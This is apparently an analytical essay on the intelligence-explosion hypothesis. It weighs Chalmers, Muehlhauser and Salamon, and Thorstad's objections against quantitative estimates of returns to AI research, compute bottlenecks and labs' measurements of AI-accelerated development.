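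The argument could hold without any gain in speed, because AI systems can also be numerous. A person whose pay rises a hundredfold cannot work a hundred times as many hours, but a group of AI copies with shared goals could spend the extra money on running a hundred times as many copies. The copies would share blind spots, so they would probably discover less than the same number of equally able but different researchers.

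The argument also does not require an exponential trend. Progress could follow one of Modis's S-curves and still carry AI far beyond humans, provided that the ceiling is far above the human level. The argument does need that assumption. Chalmers defends it by saying it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. This is a good defence, because the size of the birth canal and the energy available from food constrain human brains but not data centres.

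### How progress can slow down and then explode

It is hardest to understand why Muehlhauser and Salamon do not assume that AI progress will accelerate. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration, so they seem to have given up their own conclusion.

The refusal makes sense if it applies only to the years before human-level AI. People do most of the research in those years, and it may become steadily harder. For example, human-level AI might be 20 improvements away, with the first taking a year and each later one taking 10 per cent more work than the last. A fixed number of researchers would then need about six years for the twentieth improvement and 57 years for all 20, so AI progress would slow down throughout.

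Human-level AI then changes the number of researchers but not the difficulty of the work. The table shows how long the next 20 improvements would take if AI copies made the effective workforce a hundred times as large, and if each improvement then made it even larger.

| Workforce after human-level AI | First improvement | Twentieth improvement | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | 6.7 years | 41 years | 385 years |
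| 100 times as large, then fixed | 25 days | 150 days | 3.9 years |
| 100 times as large, then growing 5% per improvement | 25 days | 59 days | 2.2 years |
| 100 times as large, then growing 20% per improvement | 25 days | 5 days | 8 months |

Only the last row is a runaway loop, because it is the only one where each improvement adds more to the workforce than to the difficulty of the next improvement. But a single large jump in the workforce has nearly as large an effect in this example. Progress starts to slow immediately after the jump, but people still see almost four centuries' worth of it in four years. If 20 improvements are enough to reach superintelligence, Muehlhauser and Salamon's second claim would be true without any sustained acceleration.

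Careful arguments therefore need not assume acceleration before human-level AI. After it, they need either a large enough jump or improvements that outpace the growing difficulty. The hundredfold jump is a generous assumption, since a hundred times as many researchers would not work a hundred times as fast if they all had to wait for the same experiments.

The line between before and after is also less sharp than in the example. *Rebooting the singularity*, a recent paper co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought, defines the singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. AI could reach that point well before it matches people at everything. Chalmers similarly notes that the process could in principle start with a system far below human level, as long as it could improve itself. If AI does much of the research and progress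 does not speed up at all, that would be evidence against a later explosion, even though Muehlhauser and Salamon did not claim that progress would speed up early.

### An outcome with many paths

Muehlhauser and Salamon avoided detailed stories because each added step makes a story less likely. A story with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, has a 35 per cent chance of coming true. They looked instead for "convergent outcomes", which can come about in several ways and gather momentum once they begin. Their examples were the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets.

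They added that people tend to underestimate such outcomes, citing a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It describes an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag and putting them back each time:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red seven times in a row, from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Red on a single draw, from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
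| Red at least once in seven draws, from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, which is the reverse of the correct order. A long story in which each step seems likely resembles the first bet, while an outcome that could come about by any of several unlikely paths resembles the third.

Smarter-than-human minds have several possible paths. Chalmers discusses writing an AI program directly, training one by machine learning, evolving one, and simulating a brain. People might also improve their brains with genes, drugs, surgery or implants. If each of these five paths had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

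However, most of that 67 per cent comes from assuming that the paths are independent. Suppose instead that all five depend on one condition that has a 25 per cent chance of being true, and that if it is true, each path has an 80 per cent chance of success. Each path still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 25 per cent.

The second claim probably depends on a condition of this kind. People could reach human-level AI in several ways, but an explosion would require further research to keep producing improvements whichever way they took. The appeal to many paths therefore supports the first claim much better than the second. Chalmers offers a similar argument for the second. A designer who improves a system by small steps may get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse. He thinks this is less likely when there are enormously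 many directions to try, and a designer who sees a better but very different design can also switch to it directly. This is a good reason to expect that further improvement is possible, but it is little evidence of how much work each step would take.

The comparison with eyes also makes an intelligence explosion seem better supported than it is. Biologists are confident that eyes are a likely result of evolution because eyes evolved independently dozens of times, whereas nobody has ever observed an intelligence explosion.

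### Minds and bodies

Muehlhauser and Salamon did not assume that a conventional computer, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a memory, could be as intelligent as a person, so a famous objection does not apply to their argument. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can nevertheless see that such statements are true, so the human mind cannot be a computer program.

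Chalmers thinks this argument fails, but points out that it would not rule out AI even if it succeeded. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism but holds that it uses quantum processes no ordinary computer can reproduce. Engineers might build a machine that used the same processes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus similarly denied that the brain works by applying explicit rules to symbols, but left open that it might work like a network of simple connected units, which is the general form of today's leading AI models.

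If Penrose is right, an explosion could still be much slower. Muehlhauser and Salamon concede in a footnote that quantum hardware would probably be scarcer and more expensive than ordinary computers. It is also physically impossible to make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. A mind that depended on such states might therefore be impossible to copy, and the hundredfold workforce in the earlier example came from cheap copies.

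Leaving out the assumption that machines would be conscious weakens the argument less. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book for answering messages in Chinese. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers replies by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. If an AI system designs a faster chip, the chip is faster whether or not the system understands what a chip is. Muehlhauser and Salamon make the same point with chess programs, which beat people without being conscious.

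Consciousness matters more for the third claim. If machines replaced humanity, whether everything of value was lost would depend partly on whether the machines could feel anything. Chalmers mentions that people who think a life's value depends on its intelligence and complexity might even count the replacement as objectively good.

One view of the mind, a strong form of dualism, does threaten the first claim. It holds that the mind is not physical but changes what the brain does. If this is right and nobody can build a substitute for the nonphysical part, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers sympathises with some forms of dualism but sees little evidence for this one.

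Likewise, if intelligence requires a body, people can build robots, so the first claim still holds. But building a robot takes longer than copying a file, so an intelligence explosion would be slower.

"Local" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Muehlhauser and Salamon meant only that an early AI system might not be in one place. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's criticism of a "local" explosion in the other sense, a takeoff by a single project, which he and Yudkowsky had debated. Such a project could rent data centres on three continents, and the explosion would still be local in Hanson's sense. The disclaimer therefore does not answer Hanson, but the second claim does not need an answer, because it requires superintelligence to follow human-level AI and leaves open whether one team or the whole economy produces it.

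### What Chalmers gives up

Chalmers also does without infinities. A writer in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a set of responses that Hanson collected in 1998, objected that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". This is correct, and a small change to an equation shows how little it affects Chalmers:

dX/dt = 0.02X²

dX/dt = 0.02X²(1 − X/1000)

If X starts at 1 in both equations, the first makes X infinite after 50 years. The second adds resistance, so X never goes above 1,000, but it still reaches 500 only about three months after the first equation would have made it infinite. A 500-fold increase in machine intelligence would be large enough to matter to anyone alive at the time, even if X never became infinite.

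He also mostly leaves the speed explosion out of his main argument. If Good's reasoning works, it shows that each system can design a better one, but not how long that takes. To conclude that superintelligence would follow "soon", Chalmers adds that AI systems would run on much faster hardware than the brain. This is close to the assumption about speed that Muehlhauser and Salamon declined to make. Without it, he would need another reason to expect the last step to take decades rather than centuries.

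Finally, Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI. Earlier writers had been bolder:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI around 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Missed |

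The table overstates Good's confidence. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. A forecaster who gives events a 60 per cent chance should expect four in ten not to happen, so one miss is weak evidence even against Good's judgement.

Moravec's failed forecast is more instructive. He expected supercomputers to reach about 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate of what a human mind needs, around 2010. They passed that speed years earlier, but human-level AI did not follow. To predict a date for AI from computing power, he also had to know how much computing power a mind needs and when people would know how to program one. The forecast's failure is good evidence against the assumption that hardware determines progress in software, but not against Good's reasoning about what an ultraintelligent machine could do once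 it existed.

Alan Turing had already stated that reasoning without a date. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing gave his view that, once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Only the length of time between machines starting to think and surpassing us could prove him wrong, and nobody can measure that until machine thinking has started.

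Missed dates should still lower confidence that the first event will happen at all. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will never build human-level AI and a 90 per cent chance they will build it in the next 100 years, with every year equally likely. After 50 years without success, the chance of "never" should rise to 18 per cent, which weakens the prediction but does not refute it. Chalmers agrees that the failures of AI's pioneers should make people revise their expectations "in significant ways".

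A cautious forecast can also be wrong. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Some forecasters now expect it well before 2040. If they are right, his forecast was decades too late, but his argument is unaffected because "within centuries" sets only a latest date.

### Which objections reach the core

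Many objections to the singularity succeed against an assumption that Chalmers or Muehlhauser and Salamon had already dropped. The table sorts the familiar ones.

| Objection | What it attacks | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law is ending | Continued hardware trends | A later date |
| Growth follows S-curves | Exponential growth | None, unless the ceiling is near human level |
| Nothing becomes infinite | Infinities | None |
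| The predicted dates are too early | Near dates | None |
| Computers do not understand (Searle) | Conscious or understanding machines | None on the first two claims |
| The mind is not a program (Lucas, Penrose) | Conventional computers | Slower copying, at most |
| Part of the mind is not physical | Human-level AI | Possibly fatal, but with little evidence |
| Research brings diminishing returns | The step from one improvement to the next | Possibly fatal to the explosion |

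Even after careful arguments drop an assumption, a good objection to it can be useful because many people still hold it. Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligent AI and uploaded brains are possible within a century but less likely than Kurzweil's readers think. He adds that these possibilities are no reason to neglect war, poverty and disease. Muehlhauser and Salamon could agree with all of this.

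In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, attacks several assumptions that a careful argument does not make. He begins with his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. He thinks his own lifetime has brought far less change, apart from computing and reproductive medicine. This is a serious objection to the accelerating change school, but it has almost no bearing on whether a machine could design a better machine, as a reader pointed out in the comments below the article.

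Nordmann also mocks people who apply Moore's law outside computing. In 2002 a paralysed person could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 the figure was 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. They were wrong about the date, but the goal was less remote than Nordmann thought. In 2023 researchers at Stanford described a brain implant that decoded a woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, a little over a third of normal conversational speed.

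But a careful argument cannot set aside diminishing returns with a disclaimer. Chalmers calls them perhaps the most serious obstacle that could keep intelligence from building on itself. Bostrom argued that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months under a roughly constant design effort, so a smarter designer should make the doublings come faster. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's critical article answers that the effort was not constant, because more and more people worked on each doubling. A forum *Summary* of the same article adds that, over 50 years, better hardware has brought smaller and smaller gains in machine intelligence. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the returns diminish.

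### Hanson on the third claim

*2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reproduces Hanson's official reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon in the book. They had worried about machines that would surpass people in manufacturing, science, charm and strategy, and might destroy what people value as a side effect. Hanson quoted the passage with "machines" changed to "descendants" and found that it still made sense. He concluded that the worry had little to do with AI, because each generation's abilities and values change faster than the last one's did, so old people increasingly share the world with young people who are more powerful and want different things.

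If Hanson is right, the third claim depends on accelerating change in general, which Muehlhauser and Salamon had declined to assume. The reply in the post is that calling a computer virus a descendant would not make it reasonable to treat it like one. This seems right but incomplete. Children disagree with their parents about religion and politics, but they have human brains and rarely want their parents dead. The third claim does not need acceleration, but it does need the premise that an AI system's values could differ from ours far more than our children's do. That premise is missing from both the list of claims and the list of disclaimers.

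### Whether the claim is now too vague to test

A claim can be weak without being vague. A critic who suspects that nothing could count against what remains after dropping so many assumptions is partly confusing the two. "At least one of these ten coins will land heads" is much weaker than "the third coin will land heads", but just as precise. Similarly, Muehlhauser and Salamon's first claim sets a deadline of 2100, which makes it weaker than a forecast for 2030 but not harder to check.

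The probabilities are vague. If "substantial" and "good" both mean 50 per cent, the chance that people will create human-level AI this century and that an explosion will follow is 25 per cent. If both mean 10 per cent, it is 1 per cent. Two readers could accept both claims but give estimates that differ by a factor of 25, and so disagree about how much to worry.

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises ethical debates about future technology that begin with "if" and end as though the "if" had already come true. One of his examples is the claim that, if science could ever defeat ageing, anyone who opposes the research is complicit in murder. The accusation applies today even though the condition is very uncertain.

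He also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann objected that failing to prove something impossible is not a reason to take it seriously, and compared Bostrom's argument to demanding that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as an equal. The comparison is unfair, because human-level AI contradicts no evidence, unlike creationism, which contradicts a great deal. But his general point is sound, because uncertainty about 2050 is as consistent with a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI as with a 50 per cent chance, and choosing between those estimates requires a separate argument.

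Nordmann's distinction between physical and technical possibility poses a bigger problem for Chalmers's argument from brain simulation. Something is physically possible if no law of nature rules it out, and technically possible if people can build it. Chalmers starts from the fact that a computer could simulate any physical process as closely as one likes, which is a point about physics. But his argument also requires that people manage to simulate a brain within centuries, and the only support he can offer for this is the steady progress of biology and computing.

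Muehlhauser and Salamon's second claim has the if-then form that Nordmann criticises, but an "if" is harmless as long as readers remember how likely it is. They stated the "if" as a separate claim with its own probability, and spent much of the chapter arguing for it. They also answered the suggestion that people should wait and see. Anyone who decides not to fund safety research has already made a forecast, since the decision makes sense only if dangerous AI is unlikely or a long way off.

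Readers can most easily lose track of the argument at the third claim, because "destroy everything we value" is so great a harm that the probabilities before it may seem not to matter. Nordmann thought ethical concern was limited and that people should direct it at problems they already have. His example of this was global warming, where politicians first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. The danger did not depend on a scientific breakthrough.

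In 2007 an intelligence explosion had little in common with that case. But Nordmann also wrote that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by whether someone is already funding research based on it. Altman now discusses full recursive self-improvement as something people could soon choose to start, and AI companies pay for the research that would lead to it. By Nordmann's test, what those companies are trying to build deserves attention now. People can check whether AI is speeding up the companies' research without knowing what the world will look like in 2100.

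## Whether AI can speed up its own development fast enough

Better AI can do more AI research, but that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. A runaway loop requires the first effect to outweigh the second. Economists express this balance as the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Its efficiency doubles when it can do the same work with half the computing power.

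### The returns to research

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and r is 1.2. Efficiency doubles each time total effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling therefore takes 1.78/2, or about 89 per cent, as long. In general,

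time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work as the last but has only twice as many researchers, so it takes about 19 per cent longer.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure for the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency.

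| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First thousandfold gain | Second thousandfold gain | All further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 9.2 years | 52 years | no end |
| 1 | the same | 3.8 years | 3.8 years | no end |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.4 years | 9 months | over after 3.4 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 15.5 months | 18 days | over after 16 months |

This is the growth equation for a finite-time singularity with φ = 2 − 1/r, so r = 1 is the dividing line, like k = 1 in a chain reaction. r would fall below 1 as software approached physical limits, which would stop the growth before it became infinite.

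Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because the research workforce jumps when AI first replaces people. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people who do this work at the leading companies. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's systems.

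Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, since they would duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect full automation to initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Whether progress then accelerates further or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

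### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from history. If a field's software doubled in efficiency six times while total research effort doubled four times, r is 1.5.

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, several kinds of AI software | – | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden, AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three fields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |

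The first two rows come from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The third comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Its 90 per cent intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1. All the central values are above that threshold, so acceleration looks somewhat more likely than not if there are no other obstacles. Davidson and Houlden put the chance at about 60 per cent.

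Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, turned Ho and Whitfill's estimates into a forecast. They calculated that after full automation the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. Their equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is research labour. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and r is λ/β. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4.

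A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, because researchers working at the same time tend to get in one another's way, and economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still fast, but the speed of an explosion depends on more than r.

The data behind r are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would probably raise r. The estimates also cover years when companies were buying far more chips, so some progress attributed to better software may have depended on the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind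 today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that a few such innovations may explain much of the measured gain in efficiency, but also that some earlier estimates of software progress were too low, which makes an explosion more likely.

Applying any historical estimate to millions of AI researchers raises a further problem. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a billion. The economist Philip Trammell, in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible, because there are only so many useful tasks to divide research into and some problems can't be solved until others are. He still thinks automating research will probably produce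 a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for one weaker than it looks.

### The dispute over computing power

AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and running more copies of an AI researcher does not create more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the disagreement in economists' terms. If labour and computing power are complements, a shortage of chips limits what extra researchers can achieve, and the self-improvement loop dies out. If they are substitutes, extra researchers can make up for the shortage, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones.

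Economists often use the following formula for such cases. Let L be research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 today. With equal weights, the pace of progress is

P = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, P cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however large L becomes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2. An unlimited number of AI researchers, however capable, would then speed up software progress only about 30 times. The limit is very sensitive to ρ. It is 2 if ρ is −1 and about 1,000 if ρ is −0.1.

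Even a limit of 30 would allow a decade of software progress in four months, so complementarity does not make an explosion harmless. But it can stop the loop from sustaining itself well before progress reaches the limit. Ho and Whitfill consider the case where ρ is zero and computing power has two-thirds of the weight. P then has no limit, but doubling the number of researchers raises the effective research effort by only 26 per cent. This cuts the returns to about a third, so central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6, far below the threshold.

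Whitfill and Wu examined how AI companies divide their research budgets and found mixed evidence on whether labour can substitute for computing power. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to wages. If labour and computing power were complements, companies should have spent a growing share of their budgets on people to keep labour from becoming the bottleneck. They did not, which suggests that the two are substitutes. However, experiments close to the size of the leading models have become more expensive, and companies have shifted spending towards computing power, which suggests that the two are complements for those experiments.

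The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI systems might learn to do it better. But a small experiment could easily miss an idea like the transformer. Better algorithms do not necessarily reduce the number of chips that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, a company can train a leading model that is effectively twice as large, and an experiment at a tenth of that size needs as many chips as before.

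### Three loops and their delays

These calculations mostly hold the number and quality of chips fixed, but AI could improve those too. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the loops in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
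| Chip technology | many months to put new designs into factories and build up a stock of chips | about 65% | 1 million-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | 100,000-fold |

Forethought considers the slowest loop the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and output more than doubles if they also improve the design of robots. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and about 90 per cent for all three loops combined. These estimates are the researchers' judgements and leave out regulation and war.

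The possible gains would increase AI's abilities less than their size suggests. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective computing power has improved AI about as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, a software explosion that reached the physical limits would produce roughly four such steps. These could make AI far more capable than people, but not infinitely capable.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to produce explosive growth on their own may be strong enough together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled research in several parts of the economy, where an advance in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of research elsewhere produced a mathematical singularity within six years.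 The simulation is simple, but it shows that even a definite answer about the software loop would not settle whether AI can speed up its own development fast enough for a singularity.

The delays matter as much as the size of the gains. With r at 1.9, the second thousandfold gain took 18 days, but several three-month training runs can't fit into 18 days. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord therefore expects the fastest phase to end once the time per loop stops shrinking. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding ways to train models faster. The loops Ord considers range from seconds, for changes to the software tools around a model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects them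 to run out of improvements soon unless the rest of the system improves too.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they predict. The hypothesis requires growth to stay exponential or faster until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. Thorstad first argues that such a claim starts with a low probability, so its defenders need strong evidence, and showing that nothing rules it out is not enough. A reader commenting on Harris's summary of the article asked what evidence, short of an explosion, could convince Thorstad. A good candidate would be a reliable measurement showing that r stays well above 1 as research effort grows many times over, but nobody has one.

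Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold.

These figures show that returns diminish, but not that they diminish too fast for a runaway loop. Effort rose eighteen-fold over 43 years, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. This gives an r of about 5, which is also Forethought's estimate for computing power per dollar. The value would be lower for labour alone, because the effort includes spending on equipment. Still, Thorstad's best-known example comes from a field where returns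 were far above the threshold. Other readers of Harris's summary made the same point about economic growth, noting that standard models can produce runaway growth despite strong diminishing returns if AI can replace human labour. One commenter answered that the article presents diminishing returns as a reason for doubt, not a decisive obstacle.

Thorstad's next objection is that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If a computation spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast. Human decisions, slow experiments and the need for new factories can limit research in the same way. The limit stays fixed only if the set of slow steps does, and AI may take over some of them. If AI takes over 99 per cent of the work instead of 90, the limit rises from 10 to 100. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks did not prevent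 explosive growth if automation spread quickly enough. Researchers can also work around some shortages, for example by designing algorithms that learn from less data. Thorstad's objection remains strong against a sudden explosion, because there is little evidence about which tasks AI will automate last or how long they will take.

He adds that physical constraints limit growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and packing in more transistors makes chips overheat. Everyone in the debate accepts that such limits exist, so the important question is whether they are close. Forethought's estimate of a 10 trillion-fold gain from software is little more than an informed guess.

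### Exponential inputs and linear gains

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

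Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published an older form of this argument on its blog in January 2018. For more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line, although computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a vastly more intelligent machine would be only somewhat better at design. In the post's model, intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log I, so after a time T it has grown roughly in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line.

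Ord points out that a chess rating is itself a logarithm, so the straight line is partly due to the choice of units. This does not show that a machine with a higher rating would be much better at research, which the feedback loop requires.

A better answer is that more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers, even if none of them becomes smarter. The blog's equation leaves this out. Suppose ability rises by one step for every thousandfold gain in efficiency, so exponential gains in efficiency bring only linear gains in ability. With r at 1.2, the first step takes 2.4 years and the second only nine months, so ability accelerates despite the logarithm. This answer works only if the extra researchers can contribute without many more chips, so the strength of the chess argument depends on the dispute over computing power.

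### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the claim that small differences in intelligence lead to large differences in design mainly by contrasting Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that one example from the beginning of computer science, when easy discoveries still remained, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example concerns skill at design, not intelligence. Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers's argument can still be a useful list of what an intelligence explosion requires, but it provides almost no evidence that those requirements hold.

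Bostrom gave a more detailed model, in which intelligence improves at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that one unit of improvement takes. He assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. People supply a constant effort and the AI system adds an effort proportional to its own intelligence. If the two are equal at the start, when I = 1, the model becomes

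dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

Human effort alone would double an AI system's intelligence every 18 months. If the system also worked on improving itself, its intelligence would double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold in just under 18 months and become infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance falls was that Moore's law supposedly took constant effort, but that effort rose 18-fold. If recalcitrance stayed the same, the model would give only exponential growth, and if it rose, growth could be slower than that. Thorstad finds Bostrom's other reasons no stronger. One is that an AI system might improve by reading the Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and has not become superintelligent. Another is that a single clever idea in software might produce superintelligence, which mostly restates the hypothesis.

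Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's model is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the newer models. Endless exponential progress from constant effort would require r to be infinite, whereas the newer models include diminishing returns and only need r to be slightly above 1. They are also based on measurements, though rough ones, which is close to what Thorstad asked for.

### What AI companies measure

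At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, experts disagreed about whether automated research would dramatically accelerate AI development. Some regarded AI research tools as a routine extension of existing software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot settle the question, because they measure what models can do, not how much they speed up a company's research.

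Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1 per cent in March (Chan and colleagues). "Led" means that Claude did the work with only high-level human supervision. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's research judgement also seems to have improved. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real projects matched a human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

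But AI can do a rising share of the work without speeding up progress. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work only as fast as people had, the rate of progress would stay the same. If it did that part instantly and everything else took as long as before, progress would be only 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work can also slow down. At Anthropic, human review of code became a constraint as Claude wrote more of it.

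The share of work done by AI also depends on what counts as work. Suppose a team used to complete 100 useful tasks a month, and AI now adds 900 minor ones that nobody would have paid a person to do. AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, but the team may achieve little more than before. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. A comment on Redwood Research's blog called the share a relatively useless measure, because AI changes which work a company does.

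Companies can instead ask how much faster their staff work, but they must then convert that into faster progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's conversion. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold staff speed-up, about ten times what it had observed. The last column of the table assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed.

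| Estimate | Staff speed-up that doubles progress | Progress if staff work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 1.3 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | about 8 times | 1.6 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | about 5 times | 1.8 times as fast |

The same internal survey could therefore support very different conclusions. Much of the disagreement is again about how far progress depends on computing power rather than labour.

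Direct estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development have risen. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On 5 November METR published an independent assessment which, according to Globaia, found that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

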